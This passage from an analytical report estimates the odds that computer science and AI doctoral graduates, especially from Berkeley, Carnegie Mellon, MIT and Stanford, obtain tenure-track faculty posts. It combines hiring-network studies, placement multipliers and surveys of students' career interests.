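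The National Science Board's *Employed SEH doctorate recipients holding tenured and tenure-track appointments at academic institutions* (2018) gives an older series from the same survey, covering people three to five years past the doctorate (SEH stands for science, engineering and health). In computing, the share holding these appointments was 55.7% in 1993, 17.3% in 2001, 45.7% in 2006 and 23.3% in 2015. The 2001 figure covers people who graduated during the dot-com boom, when companies were hiring heavily, and the 2006 figure covers people who graduated around the crash.

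Some of the movement must be sampling error. Among computing graduates less than three years past the doctorate in 2010, 20.8% had tenured or tenure-track posts. By 2013 many of the same people had moved into the three-to-five-year group, where the share was 13.8%. Taken literally, the drop would mean that a third of new professors quit within three years, which is implausible. Any single year's figure in this series, including the 23.3%, could be off by several percentage points.

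In the same series, 41.7% of mathematics and statistics graduates held faculty posts three to five years after graduating, as of 2010, compared with 22.2% in computing. The relative gap was just as wide in 2013 but had disappeared by 2015. Mathematicians therefore probably raised the combined rate more in Hong and colleagues' earlier classes than in the later ones.

### British figures

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a much lower estimate for Britain, from a 2010 Royal Society study of PhD graduates across science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Only 3.5% spend their whole career in academia, and 0.45% become professors. These figures are not comparable with the American ones, because British universities traditionally keep the title "professor" for the most senior academics. The 0.45% would therefore exclude lecturers with permanent posts, whereas the American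 figures include new assistant professors. The British figures also combine computing with fields such as biology, where the job market is very different.

The primer gives 30% as the share who obtain a permanent academic post. If that were right, nearly nine in ten of them would have later left academia, which is hard to believe of people with permanent jobs, so it is safer not to use the 30% as a British placement rate.

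### A range for the average computer science graduate

In Hong and colleagues' data, 10% to 12.7% of graduates got faculty posts at US universities that award PhDs. That group includes mathematicians, and removing them could lower the share. If they made up half of the group and were one and a half times as likely to get posts as computing graduates, an overall rate of 10% would mean 8% for computing. A reasonable range for computing is therefore 8% to 12% within five years, with 10% as the best single guess. This estimate applies to someone who wants to run a research group and train doctoral students in the United States.

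Federal data suggest that 15% to 20% of graduates hold a tenure-track post at any US four-year institution five years later. The estimate based on graduates' plans (16%) and the one that allows for emigration (17%) both fall within that range, although they use different surveys and assumptions. The best single guess is about 17%, or one in six.

Both ranges average over all PhD graduates, from strong and weak programmes, including the many who went into industry and never applied for a faculty job.

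## How much a top programme raises the odds

Graduates of Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford are a little more than twice as likely as the average computer science graduate to become professors at research universities in the United States or Canada. They are nearly four times as likely to hold a post at one of the 25 top-ranked departments. The advantage for those top posts shrinks as programme rank falls, and most of it is gone by about tenth place. But the four departments admit unusually strong students, so the programmes themselves probably account for only part of the difference.

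### How a hiring network becomes a ranking

Most of the evidence comes from faculty hiring networks, in which each point is a university and each professor is an arrow from the university that granted their doctorate to the one that employs them. A professor at Ohio State with a Berkeley doctorate is an arrow from Berkeley to Ohio State. A professor who works at the university that granted their doctorate is a "self-hire" and appears as a loop.

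Researchers use the arrows to give each university a prestige rank. Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015), in *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks*, looked for the order of universities that leaves the fewest arrows pointing upward, from a lower-ranked university to a higher-ranked one. Suppose three universities have exchanged 15 professors:

| Doctorate from | Works at | Professors |
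|---|---|---|
| A | B | 6 |
| A | C | 4 |
| B | C | 3 |
| B | A | 1 |
| C | B | 1 |

If the order is A, B, C, only two of the 15 professors moved up, one from B to A and one from C to B. With any other order, at least four would have moved up. The ranking is therefore A, B, C, and 13% of the professors moved up.

With 200 universities, many orders tie for the fewest upward arrows. *Hierarchies in faculty hiring networks* (2015), a blog post that quotes the study at length, describes how the researchers handled these ties. They repeatedly swapped two universities at random and kept each swap unless it increased the number of upward arrows. They then averaged each university's position over the best orders they found.

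Other researchers use different algorithms but also treat a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. *Placement rank*, by Marbach, Huang and colleagues, uses PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive. The ranking counts where professors earned their bachelor's degrees as well as their doctorates, so it partly reflects undergraduate teaching.

The order of the top programmes depends on the method and the years. Clauset and colleagues ranked Stanford first, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Caltech, with Carnegie Mellon seventh. Schmidt (2020), in *Ranking CS Graduate programs*, used placements from 2005 to 2015 and put Berkeley narrowly ahead of MIT. A difference of a few places is therefore a poor reason to choose one programme over another.

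A high rank does not guarantee good odds either. Caltech ranked above 98.5% of other institutions in the 2015 study, but 27 lower-ranked institutions had each placed more computer science professors. The rank depends on where the graduates who become professors work, so a department could send nine in ten graduates to industry and still rank near the top if the rest became professors at Stanford.

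### Where computer science professors trained

Clauset and colleagues recorded where nearly 19,000 professors of computer science, business and history had trained and worked. Depending on the field, a quarter of the institutions had trained 71% to 86% of the professors, and professors worked, on average, at universities ranked 27 to 47 places below the one where they had trained.

The computer science data cover 5,032 professors at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that awarded doctorates in the field in 2011–12. Eighteen of those departments had trained half of the professors, according to *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018). Only 12% worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them.

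Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, also give 12%, but they used the same ranking and drew their 2,659 professors from the same data. Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provide better confirmation in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, which uses separate employment records for 295,089 professors in 107 fields at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. Across all fields, 20.4% of universities had trained 80% of the professors with American doctorates, and five universities had trained more than one in eight. In mathematics and computing, 13% of professors had moved up. The figure for computer science alone was 12%, according to CU Boulder's *A handful of universities may control flow of ideas, people in academia* (2022).

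The 12% is an average over all professors, including the many from top departments, who have little or no room to rise, so it is not the chance that a graduate of an ordinary programme will move up. If only 5% of the half who trained at the 18 biggest producers had moved up, 19% of the other half would have had to move up for the overall figure to reach 12%. These percentages also leave out graduates who never became professors.

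Some of the downward movement is unavoidable, because a few universities train far more professors than they can employ. To see how much, Wapman and colleagues shuffled each hiring network 1,000 times, keeping the number of professors each university had trained and hired. The real hierarchy was steeper than the shuffled ones in 94 of the 107 fields. Clauset and colleagues ran a similar test and found hierarchies 19% to 33% stronger than differences in the number of professors each university trains would produce. Departments therefore seem to favour candidates with prestigious doctorates, or with qualities that go along with them.

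### Why a large share of professors is not the same as good odds

A university can train many professors just by graduating many students. If 30 of University A's 300 PhD graduates become professors and 3 of University B's 20 do, A trains ten times as many professors, but B's graduates have better odds, at 15% compared with 10%.

The multiplier corrects for this by dividing a programme's share of professors by its share of doctorates:

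multiplier = share of professors trained / share of doctorates awarded

A's multiplier is 30% / 30% = 1, and B's is 3% / 2% = 1.5. The multiplier is also the programme's placement rate divided by the average placement rate. If a programme awards d of the field's D doctorates and trains f of its F new professors, then:

(f / F) / (d / D) = (f / d) / (F / D)

The right-hand side for B is 15% / 10%, which again gives 1.5.

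Leading departments graduate more students per professor, so dividing placements by the number of professors is not an adequate substitute for dividing by the number of graduates. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) reports Taulbee data for 104 ranked departments. In 2014, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford employed 252 of the 3,176 tenure-track professors (7.9%) but awarded 161 of the 1,404 doctorates (11.5%). That was 0.64 doctorates per professor, against an average of 0.44. Adjusting only for faculty size would make the four departments' placement record look about 45% better than it is.

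### The multiplier for four leading departments

A quarter of computer science professors in the United States and Canada come from these four universities, according to Huang, in *computer science open data*. Their joint multiplier is:

25% / 11.5% = 2.2

Graduates of the four are therefore about 2.2 times as likely as the average graduate to hold a professorship. If the average placement rate were 10%, theirs would be about 22%.

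The professors in the numerator include some who trained abroad, but the denominator includes only North American doctorates. Way and colleagues found that about 87% of computing professors had doctorates from one of the 205 North American departments. If the four universities trained 25% of all professors, they trained about 29% of those with North American doctorates, which raises the multiplier to 2.5. It would rise a little further if the count of doctorates included departments outside the 104.

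Other errors exaggerate the advantage. Huang's figure covers everyone who currently holds a post, including people hired decades ago, when the four departments may have awarded a larger share of doctorates. Their share hardly changed between 2003 (11.9%) and 2014, but many of today's professors graduated before 2003. Wapman and colleagues also found that, across all fields, professors from less productive universities were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in a given year. A count of current professors therefore reflects the chance of keeping a job as well as the chance of getting one, and overstates the advantage in hiring.

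These errors probably partly cancel. A multiplier of 2 to 2.5 is a reasonable estimate for a professorship at a research university. It may not hold for teaching-focused colleges, which Huang's 102 universities mostly exclude.

### A professorship at a top department

The advantage is much larger for the most sought-after posts. Blackburn and colleagues report where the professors at leading departments trained, and combining those figures with the doctorates awarded in 2014 gives a multiplier for each tier of programme:

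| Rank of doctoral programme | Share of doctorates | Share of professors at top 25 | Multiplier for a top-25 post | Multiplier for a top-four post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 11.5% | 43% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 5–10 | 11.9% | 16% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 11–15 | 9.2% | 8% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 16–25 | 11.0% | 11% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| All others | 56.4% | 22% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The steepest drop comes right after the fourth department. Programmes ranked 5 to 10 award slightly more doctorates than the top four but trained little more than a third as many of the professors at top-25 departments. Between ranks 11 and 25 the multiplier is about 1, and the small differences there could come from rounding. Using doctorate counts from 2003, which better suit professors already in post by 2014, lowers the 3.7 figure only to 3.6.

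The last row overstates the multiplier for lower-ranked programmes. Its 22% includes professors with foreign doctorates, but the 1,404 degrees exclude theirs, so the true multiplier for an American or Canadian programme outside the top 25 is below 0.4. The top-four column also includes professors hired by the department where they earned their doctorates. Such self-hires made up 6.6% of Way and colleagues' sample, and Wapman and colleagues found them more common at prestigious universities.

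*Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025), a study of nearly 2,000 American computer science professors, concludes that a doctorate from a highly ranked programme appears necessary but not sufficient for a top post. That programme need not be in the American top 25, since 22% of professors at top-25 departments trained elsewhere. But many of them may have come from leading universities abroad, so the figure is limited encouragement for a student at an American programme ranked 60th.

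The two multipliers can also be used to estimate the advantage outside the top 25. If the four universities trained a quarter of the 3,176 professors at the ranked departments, they trained about 794. They trained 43% of the 1,039 professors at top-25 departments, or about 447. The other 347 would then be among the 2,137 professors at lower-ranked departments:

347 / 2,137 = 16%

16% / 11.5% = 1.4

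This figure is rough because Huang's data and the Taulbee data cover different years and somewhat different universities. It suggests that a doctorate from one of the four raises the chance of a post outside the top 25 by about 40% and nearly quadruples the chance of a post inside it. Some of the gap must reflect choice, since a graduate who accepts a job at Princeton can't also take one at a department ranked 70th.

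Even so, most professors from top programmes do not start their careers at top universities. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, followed 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and became professors at American research universities. Across all fields, 40% had trained at universities in the top tenth of their subfield, but 13% got their first post at one. Even if graduates of top-tenth universities had filled all of those posts, only about a third of those graduates (13 / 40) would have got one.

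### Single departments and their records

Calculating a multiplier for one department requires its own count of doctorates, but Blackburn and colleagues give only a combined count for the four. Brown University's *Dataset of 2200 faculty in 50 top US Computer Science Graduate Programs* does count professors separately by where they trained, with 251 from MIT, 181 from Berkeley, 146 from Stanford and 121 from Carnegie Mellon. Volunteers compiled the data, and Schmidt reports that its creators expected it to be about 80% correct.

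Together the four account for 699 of the 2,200 professors, or 32%, a multiplier of 2.8. That is between the 2.2 for all research universities and the 3.7 for the top 25, as expected for a group of 50 departments.

MIT alone trained 11.4% of the professors. Its multiplier depends on how many of the four departments' 161 doctorates it awarded:

| MIT's part of the 161 doctorates | MIT's share of all doctorates | Multiplier for a top-50 post |
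|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.9% | 4.0 |
| One third | 3.8% | 3.0 |
| One half | 5.7% | 2.0 |

MIT could therefore have produced many professors because its graduates do better than those of the other three, or only because it has more graduates.

A department's placement record could settle this if it listed every graduate and their job after, say, five years. News of successful graduates can't replace such a record because it leaves out everyone else. In *Undergrads of Top CS PhDs*, a blog post about where doctoral students went to college, Gao found that MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon do not publish consolidated lists of their computer science PhD students. An outsider would have to compile a list of graduates from dissertations or personal web pages before looking up their jobs.

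Data on single departments are therefore sparse, and none of the figures for the four universities separates machine-learning graduates from the rest. Huang's hiring data cover 102 universities, which together hire about 250 computer science professors a year. They show that AI has caught up with systems (work on hardware, networks and operating systems), which had usually been the largest area. But more AI posts would help machine-learning graduates from every university, so this does not show whether a top programme helps them more or less than it helps other computer scientists.

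### Strong students or strong departments

A programme can have a multiplier above 1 without improving anyone's chances, because it may admit stronger students. Suppose that strong students have a 30% chance of becoming professors wherever they study, and other students have a 5% chance. If 60% of the students at a top programme are strong, 20% of its graduates will become professors. If 20% of the students at an average programme are strong, the rate there will be 10%. The top programme has a multiplier of 2, although moving a student from one to the other would not change that student's chances.

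Admissions committees choose applicants partly for their promise as researchers, so some selection of this kind is almost certain. The dispute is over how much of the advantage remains after accounting for this selection.

In CU Connections' *Clauset study*, Aaron Clauset argues that the top ten institutions are far more successful than the next ten at placing people in faculty jobs, and that the difference in quality is too small to explain this. Depending on the field, the top ten had trained between 1.6 and 3 times as many professors as the second ten. These figures don't account for how many PhDs each group graduated. In Blackburn and colleagues' data, the ten highest-ranked computer science departments awarded 328 doctorates in 2014, and the next ten awarded about 207 if output was even across ranks 16 to 25. The top ten therefore graduated about 1.6 times as many people, so size alone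 could account for the gap at the low end of Clauset's range.

To compare several explanations, Way and colleagues simulated the job market year by year, matching the people who were hired to the posts that departments filled. They added one characteristic at a time to see which most improved the predictions. The difference in prestige between the doctoral and hiring universities helped most, followed by the number of papers the candidate had published compared with others in the same subfield. If prestige mattered only because students at top departments publish more, the number of papers should have been the better predictor.

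Blackburn and colleagues' results also count against an explanation based on the number of papers. Researchers at the four leading departments published about as many papers a year as other computer scientists, although the most prolific of them published slightly more. They worked in larger teams, averaging 3.9 authors per paper in 2012, compared with 3.4 across the field. But neither study measured how good the papers were. Hiring committees read the work and the reference letters, and may see differences in ability that a count of papers misses.

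A department may also help its students through the people they meet. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science* (2025) found that prestige was the strongest predictor of where computer science professors worked. But people who had more co-authors during their doctorates, and co-authors closer to the centre of the field's network, got more prestigious posts than their university's rank alone would predict. A famous department makes it easier to work with well-connected researchers. But those researchers may choose to work with the most talented students, in which case the co-author effect partly reflects ability.

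A well-known affiliation can also help directly. Wapman and colleagues cite evidence that papers from prestigious institutions are accepted more often when reviewers can see who wrote them. The extra acceptances would strengthen a student's record even if the research were no better. Morgan and colleagues simulated ideas spreading between departments as professors moved. Ideas of equal quality spread faster and further if they started at a prestigious university, because its graduates worked in more places. The simulations show how such an advantage could arise, but not how much it helps a student looking for a job.

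None of these studies compares similar students who attended different programmes. The hiring models also include only people who became professors, so they can help explain why one professor works at Stanford and another at a lower-ranked university, but not why other graduates left academia. Wapman and colleagues warn that their results do not identify causes and should not shape expectations about individual hiring decisions.

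The right multiplier therefore depends on its use. The full 2.2 is appropriate for predicting the career of someone known only to have graduated from one of the four departments, since it includes the effect of selection. A student choosing between offers from MIT and a programme ranked 20th needs a smaller number, because someone admitted to MIT would probably do better than the average graduate at either place. If selection accounted for half of the advantage, attending one of the four would multiply the student's chances by about 1.6. No study has established the true fraction.

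## How many doctoral students want to be professors

In surveys taken between 2010 and 2020, 70% to 80% of computing and AI doctoral students were interested in becoming research professors. Most of the AI students were also interested in research jobs at companies, so the share whose first choice was a professorship was probably much smaller.

The odds are higher if we count only the graduates who wanted to be professors. If 12% of graduates become professors and 70% wanted to, about 17% of those who wanted the job got it. If only half wanted to, the figure is 24%.

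### How interest changes during the doctorate

In *The declining interest in an academic career* (2017), Roach and Sauermann followed 854 science and engineering doctoral students at 39 American research universities. They surveyed the students in 2010, during the first or second year of the doctorate, and again in 2013, when most were close to graduating. Both times, they asked students to ignore job availability and rate several careers, including "university faculty with an emphasis on research or development", on a five-point scale. The table counts students as interested if they rated this career "attractive" or "extremely attractive".

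| Field | Students | Interested early | Lost interest | Gained interest | Interested near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 87 | 80% | 15% | 8% | 73% |
| Engineering | 193 | 76% | 24% | 6% | 58% |
| All fields | 854 | 80% | 25% | 5% | 60% |

Computer science students were more likely than most to stay interested in becoming professors. But the sample included only 87 of them, so the true share still interested near the end of the PhD could be from about 64% to 82%.

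Foreign students were also more interested than US citizens near the end of the doctorate (73% versus 57%). About three-quarters of the sample were US citizens, but at least half of the computer science doctorates awarded in 2025 went to students from abroad, according to CRA data. Interest among today's computing students could therefore be higher than the sample suggests.

Students became more pessimistic about the odds of getting a research faculty post, but Roach and Sauermann found no significant link between this growing pessimism and loss of interest in faculty careers. Early on, students put the chance that a PhD in their field could find such a post at 49%. Three years later, those who were still interested put it at 34%, and those who had lost interest put it at 29%. Expectations fell by similar amounts in both groups.

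Among students who lost interest in becoming professors, the share who found basic research interesting fell from 87% to 53%, and the share who valued the freedom to choose projects fell from 86% to 61%. They rated their own research ability about the same as before, while students who remained interested rated theirs higher.

Discouragement may still have played a part. The survey measured students' views of the odds for a typical PhD in the field, and a student who loses confidence in their own ability may give up because they think their own odds are poor. Some students may also have decided against academia first and stopped caring about basic research afterwards.

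### Surveys of AI students

*AI Faculty Shortages*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses data from the CRA's Data Buddies Survey. Participating departments send this survey to their own students (CRA, *DBS Annual Report 2024*). In 2020, 398 doctoral students specialising in AI answered it, and 71% of them were somewhat or very interested in a research career in academia, 90% in industry research and 65% in research at government laboratories.

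At least 61% of the students must have been interested in both academic and industry research (71% + 90% − 100%). Non-research jobs were less popular in every sector, and CSET concludes that AI students care more about doing research than about where they do it. CRA's *Career Interests of Graduate Students in Computing Doctoral Degree Programs* (2019) is consistent with that conclusion. The 2,771 computing doctoral students it covers, surveyed in 2016 and 2017, were more interested in being a "computing researcher" than in the other careers listed, and a computing researcher could work at a company or a university.

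CSET's other figures come from its own survey of people who wrote AI dissertations at top-ranked American programmes between 2014 and 2018, reported in *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020). Respondents could choose up to three careers that had interested them most when they started the doctorate; 80% chose US academia and 60% the US private sector. When asked about future jobs, 75% said they were likely to consider academia and 68% a large company.

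Those percentages are probably too high for AI graduates in general, because academics seem to have been more willing to answer, and respondents tended to favour the sector they already worked in. Only 254 people, or 11% of those contacted, completed the survey, and just over half of them worked in academia. By contrast, about 32% of new AI PhDs from 2014 to 2018 went into academia, according to Taulbee data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

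### Why the answers differ

Small changes in a question can produce very different results. *Science PhD Career Preferences* (Sauermann and Roach, 2012) surveyed 4,109 doctoral students in the life sciences, chemistry and physics, but not in computing. Among life scientists, 34% called a research faculty career "extremely attractive", while 53% gave it their highest rating of the six careers listed. The second figure is larger because it includes students who rated the career only "attractive" but rated no other career higher. Some of the 53% rated another career just as highly.

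Fewer students choose academia when they have to rank careers. In *The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics*, 33.8% of doctoral students ranked research careers first, 20.5% teaching and 45.6% non-academic work. This 34% and the 71% in the Data Buddies Survey could both be true of the same students, since someone can be very interested in a professorship and still prefer a company laboratory.

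When students are asked what job they expect to get or have applied for, their answers depend partly on what they think the odds are. One Berkeley doctoral student guessed that maybe half of the computer science students in their year would want to be professors "if they thought it was tractable". This guess is hard to use because it describes what students would want if the odds were reasonable, while a count of applicants would include only those who thought it worth trying at the actual odds. Roach and Sauermann told students to ignore the availability of jobs, which avoids this problem but means their figures include people who would never apply.

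Preferences can also change quickly. Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* describes 2025 research that found disruptions to American science were making young researchers reconsider academic careers. The computing and AI surveys predate both that research and much of the recent competition for AI researchers.

### The pull of industry

Most new AI PhDs go into industry, but the share has fallen since 2022. The table uses Stanford HAI's counts for the United States and Canada and leaves out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other work.

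| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 3 | 68% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of graduates entering industry hardly changed, while the number entering academia nearly doubled. (Stanford HAI states in its summary that industry's share stayed flat, but its charts show that it fell.) Many of the extra academics may be postdocs, so the increase does not mean that twice as many graduates became professors.

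Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70% of these graduates took private-sector jobs. That is close to the 2023 figure here, but too high for 2024. The share may have risen again since then. CRA reports that it rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 among all computing PhDs.

Pay is an obvious attraction of jobs outside academia. Fortune puts a doctoral student's stipend at about $40,000 a year, while new PhDs who join hedge funds as quantitative researchers can earn more than $1 million. Graduates in Aiken and colleagues' survey found academic jobs unattractive only in salary and benefits. Pay also seems to affect who stays interested in academia. In Roach and Sauermann's study, students near the end of the doctorate rated the importance of income on a five-point scale. With each extra point, the odds of their giving a faculty career a higher rating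 were about a third lower.

Companies also have far more computing power. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites a finding that companies built all ten of the largest AI models in 2023. Yet Aiken and colleagues' respondents ranked access to computing power and data among the least important features of a job. They answered in late 2019 and early 2020, when cutting-edge models needed much less computing power, so a similar survey today might give a different result.

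Researchers who want to publish do not have to become professors. Houssard describes company labs that resemble academic ones and present papers at the main conferences. In a sample of about 9,000 AI papers with published code, teams that mixed company and university researchers were more successful than purely academic teams. But Houssard notes disputes about how open company research is.

Aiken and colleagues' respondents preferred academia for three of the things they valued most in a job: colleagues, technical challenges and the chance to pursue their own research interests. Averaged over all the factors, they rated academia slightly higher than large companies. Advisers may also steer students towards academia. In *The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education*, 79% of students thought their adviser would rank a research career first for them, more than twice the share who ranked it first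 themselves.

### Choice or failure to get a post

CSET argues that AI graduates are interested in academic jobs but there are too few posts for them. From 2000 to 2020, about 170 to 260 new computer science PhDs took academic jobs each year, although the share doing so fell. Departments filled 70% to 80% of their tenure-track vacancies in most years after 2008, with no clear decline when companies began investing heavily in AI around 2012. In 2019, AI and related specialties accounted for 18% of advertised posts but 26% of hires. If AI graduates had lost interest in academia, departments should have found AI posts especially hard to fill.

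This is good evidence that departments had enough candidates, but it doesn't show how many other graduates wanted the job. If ten people compete for each post, half of them could lose interest and departments would still fill nearly all their vacancies. The 2025 Taulbee Survey also shows that some candidates turned down offers.

A survey of neuroscientists supports the idea that many people leave academic research by choice. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience*, people who worked in teaching, non-academic research or other scientific jobs recalled starting the doctorate most interested in research-focused academia and finishing it preferring the kind of job they now had. But they may have come to like the job they could get and misremembered when their preference changed.

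The balance between choice and failure also depends on what counts as wanting the job. Suppose that 12 of 100 graduates become professors and that all 12 wanted to:

| Who "wanted" the post | Wanted it | Wanted it but have no post | Share of the 88 without a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found it attractive near the end (computer science, 2013) | 73 | 61 | 69% |
| Would want it if it seemed achievable (the Berkeley guess) | 50 | 38 | 43% |
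| Ranked research careers first (science and engineering generally) | 34 | 22 | 25% |

The share of graduates without a faculty post who had wanted one ranges from a quarter under the narrowest definition to more than two-thirds under the broadest. Both figures overstate how many tried and failed to get a post, because they include people who never applied and people who turned down an offer for a job they liked better. The shortage of posts limits how many graduates can become professors, but many of the AI graduates who miss out probably take industry research jobs that also appealed to them.

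### Dividing by the share who want the post

The placement rate combines two groups, those who want a post and those who do not:

P(post) = P(post | wants it) × P(wants it) + P(post | does not want it) × P(does not want it)

If nobody takes the job unwillingly, the second product is zero, which leaves:

P(post | wants it) = P(post) / P(wants it)

A placement rate of 12% is at the top of the likely range for computing graduates at American research universities, and 10% is the best single guess. The corrected chances are:

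| Share who want the post | If 10% of graduates get one | If 12% get one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 15% |
| 70% | 14% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 24% |

About 17% of computing graduates hold a tenure-track post at an American four-year institution within five years, and 71% of AI students are interested in research-focused academic careers. Dividing the first figure by the second would be wrong because they refer to different kinds of job. Some of the 17% work at teaching-focused colleges and may never have wanted to run a research group.

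The assumption that nobody takes the job unwillingly is probably not exactly true, but small violations change the estimates only slightly. If one new professor in ten had not wanted the job when surveyed, the 17% would fall to 15% and the 24% to 22%.

Roach and Sauermann's data allow a more realistic test, because some students change their minds. Near the end of the doctorate, 73 in 100 computer science students were interested, including 8 who had not been interested at the start. Suppose that 12 of the 100 become professors and that all 73 have an equal chance. Those 8 students would then get about 1.3 of the 12 posts. The other 10.7 would go to students who had been interested from the start. There were 80 students in that group, so their chance would be 13% instead of the 15% in the table. The 20 who were not interested at the start would have a chance of nearly 7%.

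The assumption is much weaker if "wanting" the job means ranking it first. Dividing 12% by 34% gives a 35% chance, but some people whose first choice was a company laboratory will accept a professorship if they don't get a job there. If they filled a third of the posts, the chance for those who ranked academia first would fall to 24%. A broad question about interest is therefore safer here, because it counts more of the people who would accept an offer.

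A bigger problem is that the surveys and the placement rates cover different universities. Roach and Sauermann surveyed students at large research universities, and Aiken and colleagues surveyed top-ranked AI programmes. The 10% to 12% placement rate covers graduates of both strong and weak programmes. If students at weaker programmes are less interested in becoming professors, the share of all students who want the job is below 70%, and the corrected chance is higher than 17%.

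The 17% also covers people who want the job but never apply for it, so the success rate among applicants is higher still.

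## Estimating the chances of one graduate of a top programme

A student who finishes a doctorate at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT or Stanford and wants to be a professor has about a 30% chance of getting a tenure-track post at an American research university within five years. The chance is about 35% if posts at teaching-focused colleges are included, and about 13% if only the 25 top-ranked departments are counted. These are averages for computer science graduates. Machine-learning students may have a lower chance at the top departments, and one person's chances can be far from the average.

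### Combining the three numbers

The 30% combines three estimates from the preceding sections. About 10% of computing graduates get a post at a research university (b), graduates of the four leading programmes are about 2.2 times as likely to get one (m), and about 70% of students want one (w):

P(post | top programme and wants it) = b × m / w = 0.10 × 2.2 / 0.70 = 0.31

The multiplication gives 22%, the share of all the programmes' graduates who become professors. Dividing by 0.70 gives the share among graduates who wanted the job, about 31%.

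All three inputs are uncertain. The last column shows how far the answer moves when one input changes and the others keep their middle values:

| Input | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average placement rate | 8% | 10% | 12% | 25% to 38% |
| Programme multiplier | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 29% to 36% |
| Share who want the post | 80% | 70% | 50% | 28% to 44% |
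| All three together | | | | 20% to 60% |

The share of graduates who want the post matters most to the estimate. Much of the uncertainty about that share comes from what counts as "wanting" the post, which a larger survey asking the same questions would not settle. The multiplier matters least, though it may be the main concern of students choosing between programmes.

The answer would be 20% or 60% only if all three inputs were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel. The usual way to combine independent errors in a product is to express them on a logarithmic scale, add their squares and take the square root, which gives a narrower range of about 25% to 48%.

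### Where multiplying misleads

The 70% has to describe students at the top programmes, because the multiplier already includes any difference in how many students want the job. Suppose that 70% of students at a top programme want to be professors and 22% become professors, compared with 50% and 10% at an average programme. Among those who want the job, the success rate is 31% (22 in 70) at the top programme and 20% (10 in 50) at the average one, so the top programme improves their chances by a factor of about 1.6. Multiplying the 20% by 2.2 would give 44%, which counts the difference in interest twice. Most of the surveys behind the 70% covered large research universities or top-ranked AI programmes, so the figure suits these students fairly well.

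The multiplier also already accounts for some of a student's own strengths. MIT graduates do well partly because many of them have strong research records, so only a record that stands out among MIT graduates justifies raising the 31%.

Multiplying a high probability can give an impossible result, such as 120% from doubling a 60% chance. Using odds avoids this, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure and have no upper limit. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and doubling that gives odds of 3, which is a 75% chance.

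The 31% also doesn't measure how much the programme itself helped. If half of the advantage comes from admitting stronger students, the same person would have had about a 20% chance at an average programme. That is still higher than the 14% chance for the average student there who wants to be a professor.

### Posts at the top 25 departments

About a third of the professors at ranked departments work in the top 25, so the average graduate has about a 3.3% chance of a post there. Graduates of the four leading programmes are 3.7 times as likely as average to hold one. For those who want to be professors, the formula gives:

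0.033 × 3.7 / 0.70 = 0.17

Hiring figures suggest that 17% may be too high. In CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, the units that filled assistant professor posts in 2025 hired three people each on average. At that rate, 25 departments would hire about 75 a year across all areas of computing. If 34% of them come from other schools, as in the survey overall, about 50 posts go to newcomers. People from the four programmes hold 43% of the professorships at these departments, so they might get about 21 of the 50.

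The Berkeley doctoral student who guessed that half of their year might want to be professors counted roughly 100 computer science PhD students in it, about 50 of them in AI. Berkeley trained about a quarter of the professors who came from the four programmes, so its graduates might get five or six of the 21 posts. If 50 to 70 of the 100 students want to be professors, each has an 8% to 11% chance of a top-25 post.

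Top departments may hire more newcomers than this. *A Better Understanding of the Faculty Educating Computer Science Students* (Wills, 2024) compared the faculty lists on departments' web pages in two consecutive years. New arrivals in research-and-teaching posts equalled 9% of the previous year's total. The top 25 departments had about 1,040 professors in 2014, so the same rate would mean about 94 arrivals a year, although some would be senior. Wills also confirmed only 88 moves between institutions, perhaps a tenth of all the arrivals. The comparison missed people who came from foreign universities or other kinds of department, but a tenth is far enough below 34% to suggest that the 34% figure overstates lateral hiring. If there are 94 hires a year and a tenth of them are lateral, the Berkeley students' chance rises to between 14% and 19%.

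The formula's 17% falls within the more optimistic range, and 13% is a reasonable compromise between the two counts. At either figure, the Berkeley student was right to doubt that the average Berkeley or MIT graduate could become a professor at a top-25 department.

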